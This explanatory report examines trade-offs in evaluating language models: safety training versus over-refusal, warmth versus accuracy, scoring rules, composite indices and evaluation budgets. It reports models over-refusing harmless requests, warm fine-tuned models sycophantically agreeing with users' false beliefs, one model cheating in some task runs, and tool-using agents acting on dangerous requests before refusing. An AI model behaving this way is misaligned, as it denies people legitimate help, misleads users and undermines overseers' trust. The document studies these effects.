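RealSafe-R1 training nearly doubled the share of harmful requests that the model handled safely, but the estimated gap between harmful and harmless requests did not grow, so most of the change looks like a lower threshold for refusing. SAVeR² seems to have improved the model's ability to tell the two apart. Adding harmless examples then halved over-refusal and lowered safety by 3 points, but the model still refused almost five times as many harmless requests as before its safety training.

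The SAVeR² version in the main comparison kept its general ability, and it has the same scores on harmful requests as the version without harmless examples. The main results therefore do not show that a single version had a high safety score, preserved general ability and a lower over-refusal rate.

### Warmth and accuracy

Training for a quality unrelated to safety can also have side effects. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama, to sound friendlier. They used real conversations between people and chatbots, with the chatbots' replies rewritten in a warmer style and the content kept the same as far as possible. An earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher,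 2025), reports a training set of 1,617 conversations.

The warm models had higher error rates on all four tests, by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points, and it reached 11.9 when the user mentioned feeling sad. When users stated a false belief along with the question, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. In the researchers' illustration, a user who feels down says that the Earth is flat, and the warm model offers sympathy and agrees.

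Most general tests would not have shown the change. The warm models did about as well as the originals on school maths and on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on MMLU. They also refused harmful requests at similar rates.

Any fine-tuning can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations with replies rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, which rules out the conversations and fine-tuning itself as the main cause of the warm models' extra errors. The warm and cold replies may differ in more than warmth, so it is still unclear which part of the warm style increases errors. Simply instructing two of the models to be warm also increased their errors, but less consistently.

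A model can express sympathy and still say that the Earth is round, so friendliness does not require false answers. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people who write warmly also tend to avoid contradicting others, so a model that learns warmth from human text also learns to avoid contradicting people. Refusal triggers arise in a similar way, when a model learns two things together because they appear together in its training data.

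### Truthfulness and refusal

Scores for truthfulness and for strictness about harmful requests are almost uncorrelated across models, but intervening on one can still change the other. Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* by steering Llama-3-8B-Instruct, that is, changing its internal activity while it runs. They trained a small add-on to make the model answer TruthfulQA questions wrongly, then applied it in reverse to push the model towards true answers.

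| Strength of steering towards truth | TruthfulQA accuracy | Harmful answers on AdvBench | Harmful answers on StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 13.8% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 15.6% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 20.2% | 27.9% | 40.9% |
| 5 | 26.1% | 74.8% | 66.5% |

Mild steering had little effect on the model's truthfulness or its resistance to harmful requests. At a strength of 3, the model became somewhat more truthful but lost much of that resistance. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to attention heads, which carry information from one word to another. Some of the heads most involved in false answers were also involved in refusals. When the researchers interfered with 20 of these shared heads, the model gave more harmful answers.

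Strong steering can disrupt a model in many ways, so part of the effect may come from the steering's strength rather than its direction. Comparing it with equally strong steering in a random direction would help to separate the two. The shared heads do not make the trade-off inevitable. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a way to fine-tune a model while protecting the internal features linked to refusal, and report that it preserves refusals without making the model less useful.

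### Who bears the cost

An average safety tax can hide large differences between users. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) compared four models with copies altered to remove their tendency to refuse. Both versions of each model answered harmless questions on sensitive subjects in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai, and GPT-5-mini judged which answer was more helpful. The paper defines a language's safety cost as the share of comparisons that the altered copy wins. If that copy won 40% in English and 55% in Korean, for example, the safety cost would be 15 points higher for Korean speakers.

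In most of the other languages, the safeguards blocked more harmless requests than in English. In many of them, the safeguards also prevented fewer harmful answers. The threshold model explains how both can happen. Suppose that in English, harmless requests average 0 and harmful ones average 2, so a threshold of 1 refuses 16% of the harmless requests and 84% of the harmful ones. In another language, the language model is worse at separating the two, and the averages are 0.5 and 1.5. The same threshold now refuses 31% of harmless requests and only 69% of harmful ones.

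In some languages, Qwen3-32B's safeguards had only small drawbacks because they rarely took effect. Chinese speakers got nearly the same protection as English speakers, but with most of the models they faced larger drawbacks.

Refusals explain only part of the loss in helpfulness. On the hardest set of questions, the loss closely tracked the refusal rate. On the two easier sets, the models with safeguards refused hardly any more often than the copies with refusals removed, but their answers were still less helpful, mainly because they gave less practical detail and covered less of the topic. Measuring over-refusal alone would miss this loss. Yoon and colleagues' comparison is limited because removing refusals from a finished model may not produce the same model as leaving out safety training. They tried to address this by also safety-training matched models themselves.

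### Training methods and how far their gains transfer

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* compares four ways of training a model on people's preferences. PPO trains a separate model to score answers and uses reinforcement learning to raise the main model's scores. DPO learns directly from pairs of better and worse answers, without a scoring model. KTO needs only a good-or-bad label for each answer, and ORPO combines learning from pairs with imitation of good answers. The researchers applied all four to LLaMA-7B, a model from 2023, using a mixture of ordinary and safety examples.

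| Method | Harmful requests answered: data like the training data | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only, before any of the four | 17.4% | 57.9% | 91.4% |
| ORPO | 7.4% | 39.0% | 50.1% |
| KTO | 4.5% | 31.2% | 37.1% |
| PPO | 6.1% | 18.0% | 0.4% |
| DPO | 1.9% | 12.6% | 2.6% |

Gains on requests like those in the training data often failed to carry over to other requests. ORPO and PPO look similar in the first column, but the model trained with ORPO complied with half of the DataAdvisor requests, while the one trained with PPO complied with almost none. An evaluator who tested only familiar requests would have missed this difference.

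None of the methods refused more than about 2% of harmless requests in these runs, so the safety gains appear to have caused almost no over-refusal. But the researchers measured false refusals on ordinary instructions, which rarely look dangerous, so XSTest or OR-Bench would have been a harder test.

No method was best at everything. DPO's model was among the safest and the most factual, and when it refused a harmful request it often suggested a safe alternative, but its answers to ordinary questions were too long. PPO's model had the best balance between offering alternatives and being brief. Suggesting an alternative necessarily makes a refusal longer, but a model could do this and still keep its ordinary answers short.

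### How a scoring rule creates a trade-off

Sometimes a model appears to lose ability only because of how the evaluator counts. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs L points, and the model has probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p − L(1 − p).

If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points and declining earns 0, answering has a higher expected score than declining when the probability p of being correct is greater than L/(1 + L). This threshold is 80% for a 4-point penalty and 50% for a 1-point penalty.

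If a model has no information about the birthdays of 1,000 people and guesses a date for each, it will be right about 3 times and wrong about 997 times. On a test that counts only correct answers, it scores higher than a model that answers "I don't know" every time. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare this to students who bluff in exams.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested the effect on 4,326 factual questions. Each model answered every question twice, checked whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. The table shows points per 100 questions, without and with this check.

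| Model | Correct answers | Correct minus incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 43 → 52 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 5 → 28 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 2 → 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 7 → 14 |

The check made every model better on the second measure but lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. For GPT-5, it removed about 30 wrong answers per 100 questions, along with 7 correct ones. It is therefore worth using if a wrong answer does more than about a quarter as much harm as a correct answer does good.

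Kalai and colleagues recommend stating the scoring rule in the question. When they told the models that only correct answers counted, the version with the check did slightly better than the version without it, even on accuracy. This shows that a model can guess when guessing is appropriate and hold back otherwise. It does not show that declining leaves accuracy unchanged, because for this test they changed the check to pick the better of the two answers and never decline. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when the question included an instruction to make its best guess, so its lower score was partly due to not guessing rather than not knowing. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users seldom say how serious a mistake would be.

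A better rule can also improve training. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers often worsens calibration. Its researchers had models state a confidence c with each answer, and added a Brier score to the reward. If a correct answer earns 1 point and the reward subtracts the Brier score, whose expected value is (c − p)² + p(1 − p), the expected reward is

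p − (c − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (c − p)².

The first term grows as the answer becomes more likely to be right, and the second is smallest when the stated confidence equals the true probability of being right. The reward is therefore highest when the model gives the best answer it can find and states its confidence accurately, so the two goals do not conflict. The researchers report that both accuracy and calibration improved.

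### Trade-offs from the task, the method and the metric

An evaluator can look for the source of a loss by changing one thing at a time. If a different scoring rule turns the loss into a gain on the same answers, the metric is at least partly responsible. The drop in accuracy from Kalai and colleagues' check is an example. There is still a real trade-off, because a model that declines to answer when it is unsure will miss some lucky guesses, but whether declining lowers its score depends on the metric.

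If different training achieves the same goal with less harm to other dimensions, the extra harm came from the training method. The method caused most of the safety tax on s1.1-7B and most of the over-refusal in the Llama 3 model trained on Alpaca. It probably also caused the errors of warm models. To confirm this, someone would have to train a model on warm replies that often correct the user and show that it stays as accurate as the original model.

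Other trade-offs come from the task. A nurse and someone planning a poisoning might type the same question about the lethal dose of a drug. A model that receives only the text has to use the same policy for both, so greater protection against the poisoner means less help for the nurse. More training can't separate two identical messages, but additional information might, such as the fact that the question came through a hospital's own system.

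It is easier to show that a trade-off is avoidable than to show that it is unavoidable. A single method that improves both qualities proves that earlier results were not the best achievable, whereas repeated failures may only mean that nobody has found the right method yet.

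## Whether dimensions should be combined into one score

A hospital with separate scores for three models has to choose one to buy, and a regulator has to allow a release or block it. If one model is more accurate and another refuses harmful requests more reliably, choosing either implies a judgement about how to weigh accuracy against reliable refusal. People who favour composite scores, which combine several scores into one number, want evaluators to state that judgement as a formula others can check. A single scale also makes some facts easy to state. For example, Epoch AI can report that GPT-4 led its capabilities index for about a year and that the next-longest lead lasted little more than three months.

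People who favour a profile of separate scores worry that an average can hide weaknesses. *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (2025) reports overall safety scores from 52.4% to 86.2%. The models averaged 95.7% on misinformation but only 24.3% on privacy and impersonation, and a buyer who saw only the overall scores would not know about that weakness. A combined score also needs a formula, and according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, no framework exists for navigating trade-offs between dimensions such as privacy and fairness.

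Some scores make no sense when combined. Gray Swan reports that Gemini 4 Neon's safeguards against biological misuse have a 6.2% chance of failing in a single attack, and that the model cheated in 8.0% of its runs on ordinary tasks. The average, 7.1%, has no clear meaning because the first figure is a rate per attack and the second is a rate per run.

### Weights, floors and the lowest score

Two invented models show how much depends on the formula.

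| | Capability | Factuality | Safety | Equal weights | Weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 80 | 40 | 70 | 82 | 40 |
| Model B | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 |

A weighted mean multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results, with weights that sum to 1. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, model A gets 0.6 × 90 + 0.3 × 80 + 0.1 × 40 = 82. Model A ranks above model B with these weights, but below it when the weights are equal or when the models are compared by their lowest score.

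The weights in a composite score determine how much of a gain on one dimension makes up for a loss on another. With weights of 0.6 on capability and 0.1 on safety, one extra point of capability makes up for six lost points of safety. An evaluator who chose 0.1 to mean "safety counts a little" may not have intended that tradeoff. The weights also affect what developers work on. If gaining a point takes the same effort on either dimension, a developer who wants a higher composite score should put all their effort into capability.

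Real indices also let a gain on one measure offset a loss on another. Version 5 of the Intelligence Index, launched in October (Artificial Analysis, 2026), gave 5% of the weight to avoiding false answers and 15% to a coding test. A model that loses 20 points on the false-answer measure loses one point overall, and a gain of 7 points on the coding test more than offsets that loss. At launch, the two leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 (58) and GPT-6 Astra (57), were one point apart.

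A test's influence on the ranking also depends on how much models' scores on it differ. If every model scores between 97 and 99 on a test with a weight of 25%, the test can shift a comparison by at most half a point. If that test measured safety, the publisher could truthfully advertise the index as "25% safety" even though safety barely affected the ranking. Artificial Analysis (2026) removed one test from its Decision Index, a separate composite for models that make decisions about things like documents, because the test was nearly saturated.

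Weights matter less when the dimensions are closely correlated. Suppose two evaluators have opposite priorities and give three standardised dimensions weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. If each pair of dimensions correlates at r, the two composite scores correlate at

(r + 0.21(1 − r)) / (r + 0.46(1 − r)),

where 0.21 is the sum of the products of the two evaluators' weights and 0.46 is the sum of the squares of either one's. For r = 0.675, the average among the capability benchmarks in the *Safetywashing* study, the result is 0.90. If r is only 0.10, the result is 0.56. Safety may be closer to the second case, because Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found separate factors for refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Two people who disagree about priorities can therefore share a capability index without much trouble, but they may well disagree about which model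 is safest overall.

A floor is a minimum score on one dimension that no strength elsewhere can make up for. With a floor of 50 on safety, model A is excluded whatever the weights. Floors suit harms that nobody would accept in exchange for better coding, but a score of 49 fails and a score of 51 passes, and many benchmarks can't measure a difference that small. An evaluator can set the floor a few points above the level needed, or measure how far each score falls below the minimum, as *Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) does for one of its comparisons. With a minimum of 60 on every dimension, model A falls short by 20 points on safety and model B doesn't fall short, while a score of 59 falls short by only 1 point.

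The minimum rule ranks each model by its lowest score. It fits the remark in NIST's risk framework that trustworthiness is only as strong as its weakest characteristics. It also gives model A's developer an incentive to work on safety, because nothing else would raise the model's score. But the rule ignores all the other scores, so a model with 41 on all three dimensions would beat model A, and models with the same lowest score would tie. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which grades companies rather than models, gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ overall and Google DeepMind a C. All three would tie under the minimum rule because their lowest grade was a D, for existential safety.

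The rule also works only if scores are comparable across dimensions. A 40 on a very hard safety test may be a better result than a 60 on an easy factuality test. Measurement error tends to push the lowest score down, and the effect grows with the number of dimensions. If a model's true score is 75 on each of ten dimensions, and each measurement has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 3 points, its lowest measured score will be about 70 on average. NIST's remark is therefore better read as advice to look for the weakest characteristic than as a formula for ranking models.

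### Arrow's theorem and rankings that go in a circle

To combine accuracy and running time into one score, an evaluator must decide how much accuracy a second is worth. The evaluator can avoid this by only ranking the models on each metric and saying that one model beats another if it ranks higher on more metrics. The metrics then correspond to voters and the models to candidates, so results from voting theory apply.

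The best known is a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. In benchmark terms, if there are at least three models and two metrics, no rule for turning the metrics' rankings into an overall ranking can meet all of these conditions:

- The rule works for every possible combination of rankings.
- The overall ranking is consistent, so if X is above Y and Y is above Z, then X is above Z.
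- If every metric places X above Y, so does the overall ranking.
- No single metric decides every comparison.
- The order of X and Y depends only on how the metrics rank those two models, whatever other models are in the table.

Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, looked for these problems in HELM's results on MMLU, which cover 57 subjects. On one of these subjects, Formal Logic, three models had these scores. Lower is better for time and length.

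| | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length. Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time. GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. These majority results form a cycle, so no ranking of the three models agrees with all of them.

Gordienko and colleagues searched every set of three models and every set of three metrics from a list of six, and found at least one such cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects. A single cycle was enough for a subject to be counted, so this does not mean that most comparisons are cyclic. When they fixed the metrics as accuracy, time and length and tried 83 sets of models, the majority results gave a consistent ranking in 81% of cases.

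Rankings let the evaluator avoid deciding how much a gain on one metric is worth in terms of another, but they discard the size of every difference. The Formal Logic example shows this problem, which is simpler than the cycle. GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 by two metrics to one because it is 0.08 seconds faster and its answers are a fraction of a byte shorter, although GPT-4 is 25 percentage points more accurate. Few buyers would give up that much accuracy for such small gains.

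Averaging each model's ranks avoids cycles but violates the last of Arrow's conditions. On High School World History, Gordienko and colleagues ranked the 15 most accurate models by their average position on accuracy, time and length. Claude 3 Opus came third, ahead of Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. They then added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15. Llama 2 was faster than Claude 3 Opus, which dropped one place on time, but slower than GPT-3.5, which kept its place. Claude 3 Opus fell to fifth overall, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5, although the three models' own results had not changed. Adding one model reversed the order of at least one pair of existing models in 44 of the 57 subjects.

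Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to a plain average of scores, because the average uses the scores themselves and not just their order. Rofin and colleagues built up a leaderboard of 30 systems one at a time. Adding a system never changed the order of two existing ones under the average score, but it did so about eight times per run under a rule equivalent to average ranks. This stability depends on the scores having a common unit. If an evaluator creates one by standardising against the models in the table, adding a model changes the mean and the spread, which can change the order of the existing models.

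Safety grades can have the same weakness. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* warns that a good grade means a chatbot's risk is no higher than that of reference models available today, not that it is risk-free. A chatbot's grade could therefore fall because the reference models improved.

### When the metrics agree enough

Arrow's theorem assumes a rule must work for every possible combination of rankings, but real metrics don't produce every combination. Gordienko and colleagues examine three patterns of rankings that prevent cycles under majority voting and allow a rule to meet the other four conditions. The first two patterns in the table below also require an odd number of metrics.

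Rankings are single-peaked if the models can be arranged along a line so that each metric ranks models lower the further they are, in either direction, from its top model. On the subject Human Aging, the newer of two GPT-4 versions was the most accurate, GPT-3.5 was the fastest and the older GPT-4 gave the shortest answers. These rankings are single-peaked with the older GPT-4 in the middle of the line. Although each metric has a different top model, the older GPT-4 ranks above each of the other two on two of the three metrics.

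Rankings are group-separable if every set of three or more models contains a group that each metric ranks either entirely above or entirely below the rest of the set. This can happen when some models are both less accurate and slower than others. Near-agreement means that any two metrics order at most one pair of models differently.

Gordienko and colleagues tested 3,486 combinations of models and metrics and counted how often each pattern held in all 57 subjects.

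| Pattern | All combinations | Accuracy metrics only | With time or length included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-peaked | 40.9% | 99.0% | 33.1% |
| Group-separable | 34.7% | 88.0% | 27.5% |
| Near-agreement | 13.2% | 79.3% | 4.3% |

At least one pattern held throughout in 46.5% of the combinations. The accuracy metrics differ only in details such as how much extra text they allow around a correct answer, so their agreement is unsurprising. The hard cases are the 760, counting each subject separately, in which accuracy, time and length each rank a different candidate first. At least one pattern held in only a third of these.

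These patterns guarantee that majority voting gives a consistent ranking, but it can also give one without them, so an evaluator whose data lack them can still check. If the ranking is inconsistent, one model may still beat all the others. If none does, Gordienko and colleagues suggest a shortlist made up of the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. The buyer can then choose from the shortlist by whichever quality matters most. Gordienko and colleagues also advise checking whether small changes alter the result. When they resampled the test questions, the original winner still beat every other model 87% of the time, but the full ranking stayed the same only 76% of the time.

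Zhang and Hardt (2024) found a related trade-off between diversity and stability in multi-task benchmarks. A benchmark is diverse when its tasks rank models differently, and stable when irrelevant changes, such as adding a weak model, don't change the overall ranking. More diverse benchmarks tend to be less stable. The HELM results fit this finding, since three versions of accuracy nearly always give a stable order but add little information beyond what one gives. Adding dimensions because they differ from the existing ones will therefore probably make the overall ranking less stable, which gives evaluators more reason to publish the separate scores.

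### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

Artificial Analysis's Safety Index, launched on 1 December 2026, combines scores in a narrower area. It uses versions of four public tests (FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench) and the company's own AA-Safety-Adversarial, which tests whether models still refuse when common tricks are used. The requests include both harmful ones and harmless ones about the same type of harm.

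Artificial Analysis's index combines the share of harmful requests refused with the share of harmless requests answered, because a model that refused everything would come first if only refusals counted. The index uses a mean that gives refusals more weight because the harms are so serious. The table shows how such a mean would score four invented models, assuming an ordinary weighted average with two thirds of the weight on refusals. The first two models are equally good at telling harmful requests from harmless ones and differ only in their threshold for refusing.

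| Model | Harmful refused | Harmless answered | Equal weights | Two thirds on refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate threshold | 84% | 84% | 84 | 84 |
| Strict threshold | 93% | 69% | 81 | 85 |
| Lenient | 50% | 95% | 73 | 65 |
| Refuses everything | 100% | 0% | 50 | 67 |

The extra weight on refusals puts the stricter model first, so the weights determine how cautious a developer should make a model to get the best score. They also rank the model that refuses everything above the lenient one. That order may be right for a company worried about weapons, but a medical charity would probably disagree. A weighted harmonic mean, similar to the F1 score, would give the model that refuses everything a score of 0.

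The Safety Index does not yet cover some risk areas, such as bias and privacy, and it also leaves out truthfulness. Truthfulness is a separate factor from refusal strictness, so a high Safety Index score is weak evidence that a model's answers are true.

A score based on refusals can also miss actions that an agent takes before refusing. 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a test by Arena, a company best known for ranking models by users' votes. Arena gave 15 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, 735 dangerous requests taken from real conversations, and let them use tools in an isolated environment. The models complied in about 15% of runs. In 29.5% of cases, a model took an action before refusing. Some of those actions may have been harmless, such as opening a file, but a score based only on the final answer would treat all these cases as if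 the model had done nothing. Over five attempts at the same request, average compliance rose to 28.8%.

Artificial Analysis plots both the Safety Index and the refusal rate against its Intelligence Index, so readers can see whether more capable models score higher. However, the company tests proprietary models through their developers' own services, which may include separate safety filters, and runs open-weight models locally without such filters. Proprietary models also lead on capability, with the best of them 12 points ahead of the best open-weight model on the Intelligence Index in October. The filters alone could therefore make safety scores rise with capability across the full set of models. Artificial Analysis also publishes a separate chart for open-weight models, which allows a fairer comparison.

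Other evidence suggests that choosing the most capable model does not reliably get a buyer the safest one. In late 2025, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* described Gemini 3 Pro as the strongest model on nearly all general capability benchmarks but behind other leading models on safety. In Arena's test, Kimi K3.1 Pro, the top open-weight model on the Intelligence Index in October, complied in 8.4% of runs, compared with 3.6% for Inkling 2 Small.

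### Who should set the weights

The publisher of an index usually chooses its weights and can change them. In November Artificial Analysis cut the weight of two tests in its Decision Index from 25% to 15% and that of a third from 25% to 10%. When it moved to version 5 of the Intelligence Index, the gap between the leading model and the best open-weight model widened from 3 points to 12. The new tests presumably explain most of the increase. These revisions had good reasons, including replacing public tests with private ones that developers can't train on, but anyone who compares scores from different versions may mistake a revision for progress or decline.

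Equal weights are not neutral either. EuroSafeAI's *Research Output* page describes an overall grade that weights each dimension equally, so splitting one dimension into two would double its influence, as with near-duplicate benchmarks. Rofin and colleagues deal with a similar problem among tests by giving each group of related tests one vote, divided equally within the group.

Another option is a panel of experts. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* reports that seven experts graded nine companies for the summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's index, and that the final grades are averages of their assessments. A panel's grade depends less on one person's priorities, but averaging hides disagreement. A company that every expert graded C could receive the same final grade as one whose grades were split between A and F.

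Buyers know their needs best, so they should usually decide how much weight each dimension gets in their own purchases. But they do not always bear the consequences. A bank that gives fairness a low weight saves itself trouble but harms the applicants it wrongly rejects. Minimum standards for harms to other people should therefore come from regulators or from a process that includes those affected. Buyers can then apply their own weights to the models that meet those standards.

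Whoever sets the weights should do so before seeing the results, because a developer can nearly always find a formula that puts its own model first. They should also report how much the weights would have to change to produce a different winner. In the first example, if capability counts twice as much as factuality, models A and B tie when safety has 25% of the weight. Model A wins whether safety has 10% or 15%, so a buyer doesn't need to decide between those two weights. If one model is at least as good as another on every dimension and better on some, no set of positive weights can rank it lower.

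A scorecard can also combine some dimensions and report others separately. Artificial Analysis leaves cost out of the Decision Index and plots it on a separate axis. In November, the top three models scored within a point of each other, while the cost of a million tasks ranged from $14 to $859 across the models tested. *A Comprehensive Evaluation framework of Alignment Techniques for LLMs* uses a dashboard for the same purpose, so that readers can see a trade-off before anyone decides how to resolve it.

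## How to spend a limited evaluation budget

Few evaluators can afford to measure everything they would like. Costs have risen mainly because developers now test models as agents. An agent may take dozens of steps to finish one task, and the evaluator pays for each step.

### What evaluations cost in 2026

In June 2026, one pass through a software benchmark typically cost hundreds of dollars, according to *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026). The figures come from a leaderboard that runs models through an agent program called OpenHands.

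| Model | Commit0 (54 tasks) | GAIA (165 tasks) | SWE-bench Verified (500 tasks) | SWT-bench (500 tasks) | SWE-bench Multimodal (517 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 5 | $674 | $1,305 | $715 | $735 | $2,270 |
| GPT-5.5 | $300 | $122 | $760 | $460 | $1,453 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $64 | $297 | $935 | $810 | $641 |

An evaluator can't predict the cost of testing a model from its price list, because each model was the cheapest to test on at least one benchmark. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports a median cost of roughly $800 for running one agent on eight benchmarks. Harder tasks cost more. One evaluation on PaperBench, where an agent has to reproduce 20 research papers, costs about $9,500, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026).

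Most of these prices are for a single run, but agents are inconsistent from one run to the next. Hugging Face cites a result on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, where an agent succeeded on 60% of tasks in one attempt but only 25% when it had to succeed in all eight attempts. If it had a 60% chance of success on every attempt at every task, it would have passed fewer than 2% of tasks all eight times, so it must have been more reliable on some tasks than on others. An evaluator can learn this only by paying for repeated runs. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard spent about $40,000 testing nine models on nine benchmarks once, so eight runs would cost about $320,000.

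Costs also rise as benchmarks get harder. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 cost $3.76 per task on the Intelligence Index at its highest effort setting. Artificial Analysis' page on the model, *Claude Fable 5.1*, lists $10.85 per task on what appears to be a newer version of the index, although Anthropic's basic prices are unchanged.

Investigations can cost far more than benchmarks. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, spent $400,000 on tokens (the units of text that AI companies charge for) in a single investigation of a hack of Hugging Face. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, reports that OpenAI paid for the tokens. Few outside evaluators could afford such work without a developer's money, which makes their independence harder to guarantee.

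Waiting for prices to fall is also risky, because once a dangerous capability is cheap to test, people can misuse it cheaply too. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk, estimates that thorough and timely tests of new capabilities may cost millions of dollars a year, while the same capabilities soon become much cheaper to run.

### Which dimensions could change the decision

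If a company will release its model regardless of a test's result, the test has no value for that decision. The value of information is the expected gain from making a decision after a measurement instead of before it. Evaluators can use it to compare tests of very different dimensions.

Suppose a company is deciding whether to release a customer-service chatbot. In thousands of dollars, a sound chatbot earns 20, a chatbot with a certain flaw loses L, and holding the chatbot back earns 0. If the flaw has probability p, releasing without a test has an expected value of

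20(1 − p) − pL.

With a perfect test, the company would release the chatbot only if it is sound, which is worth 20(1 − p). The test is therefore worth pL if the company would otherwise have released the chatbot untested. The table treats each of three invented flaws as if it were the only one possible.

| Flaw | Probability | Loss | Value of releasing untested | Value with a perfect test | Value of the test |
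|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous advice | 0.1 | 100 | 8 | 18 | 10 |
| Factual errors | 0.3 | 30 | 5 | 14 | 9 |
| Long-winded answers | 0.5 | 5 | 7.5 | 10 | 2.5 |

The company is most uncertain about long-winded answers, since the odds are even, but this is the least valuable dimension to test because a wrong guess would do little harm.

A bigger possible loss does not always make a test more valuable. If the loss from dangerous advice were 1,000 instead of 100, the company would not release the chatbot untested. A perfect test would then be worth 18, the expected gain from releasing the chatbot if it passes.

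Real tests make mistakes. If a test catches a share s of flawed chatbots and wrongly rejects a share f of sound ones, its value falls to

s · pL − f · 20(1 − p).

Suppose the only available test for dangerous advice catches 50% of flawed chatbots and wrongly rejects 10% of sound ones. That test is worth 5 − 1.8, or 3.2. A factuality test that catches 90% of flawed chatbots and wrongly rejects 5% of sound ones is worth 8.1 − 0.7, or 7.4. If the two tests cost the same, the company should buy the factuality test first. If their prices differ, it should subtract each test's price from its value before comparing them.

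The probabilities are usually guesses, and the order can depend on them. If the chance of dangerous advice were 0.05, a perfect test for it would be worth 5 and factuality would come first. The calculation is still useful because it shows which guesses affect the order. Unlike NIST's Measure 1.1, it also accounts for a test's accuracy and price.

Treating each flaw alone can mislead. Suppose instead that the chatbot may have any of the three flaws independently, that it earns 20 only if it has none, and that losses add up. Its chance of having no flaws is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5, or 31.5%. Releasing it untested has an expected value of 6.3 − 21.5 = −15.2, so the company would hold it back. If a perfect test then found no dangerous advice, the expected value would rise only to −4.5 and the company would still hold it back, so that test alone is worth nothing. Testing for both dangerous advice and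 factual errors is worth about 4.7, because the chatbot has a 63% chance of passing both and would then be worth releasing. Companies should therefore compare sets of tests as well as single ones.

### Which dimensions repeat each other

A second test is worth less if the first one already predicts its result. The square of the correlation between two scores gives the share of variance in one that the other explains. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found a correlation of 0.89 between HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which leaves about 21% of the variance in either score unexplained. The correlation between their refusal and truthfulness factors was only 0.01, so each factor explains almost none of the variance in the other. A buyer who has HarmBench results and cares equally about refusal and truthfulness should therefore run a truthfulness test before SORRY-Bench.

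Even 21% unexplained variance can matter, because prediction error scales with its square root, about 0.46. If models' scores on the second benchmark have a standard deviation of 15 points, predictions from the first will typically miss by about 7 points. That is accurate enough to discard a very weak model but not to choose between two similar ones.

A strong negative correlation between two tests is a poor reason to skip one of them, even though it also makes the result predictable. The negative correlations between OR-Bench-Hard and the two refusal benchmarks leave 41–55% of the variance unexplained. A buyer most wants to find the models that break this pattern by refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

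All these correlations come from past models and may not hold for new ones. A developer could train a new model on requests like those in HarmBench and raise its score from 70% to 95%, while its SORRY-Bench score stayed at 70%. An evaluator who relied on the old correlation would wrongly infer that both scores had risen. A correlation may also disappear among the models a buyer is seriously considering, as the one between safety and practical advice mostly disappeared among the leading models on HearsayBench.

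Running a small random sample of the skipped benchmark gives some protection against a wrong prediction. With 50 items, a score near 70% has a standard error of about 6 points, so a result of 70% would be clearly below a predicted 95%. The evaluator could then run the rest of the benchmark.

### How many items a test needs

If an evaluator picks n items at random and a model passes a share p of them, the standard error of the score is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a model that passes 80%, this is 4 percentage points with 100 items and 2 points with 400. Halving the error takes four times as many items, so the last few hundred items of a long benchmark add little precision.

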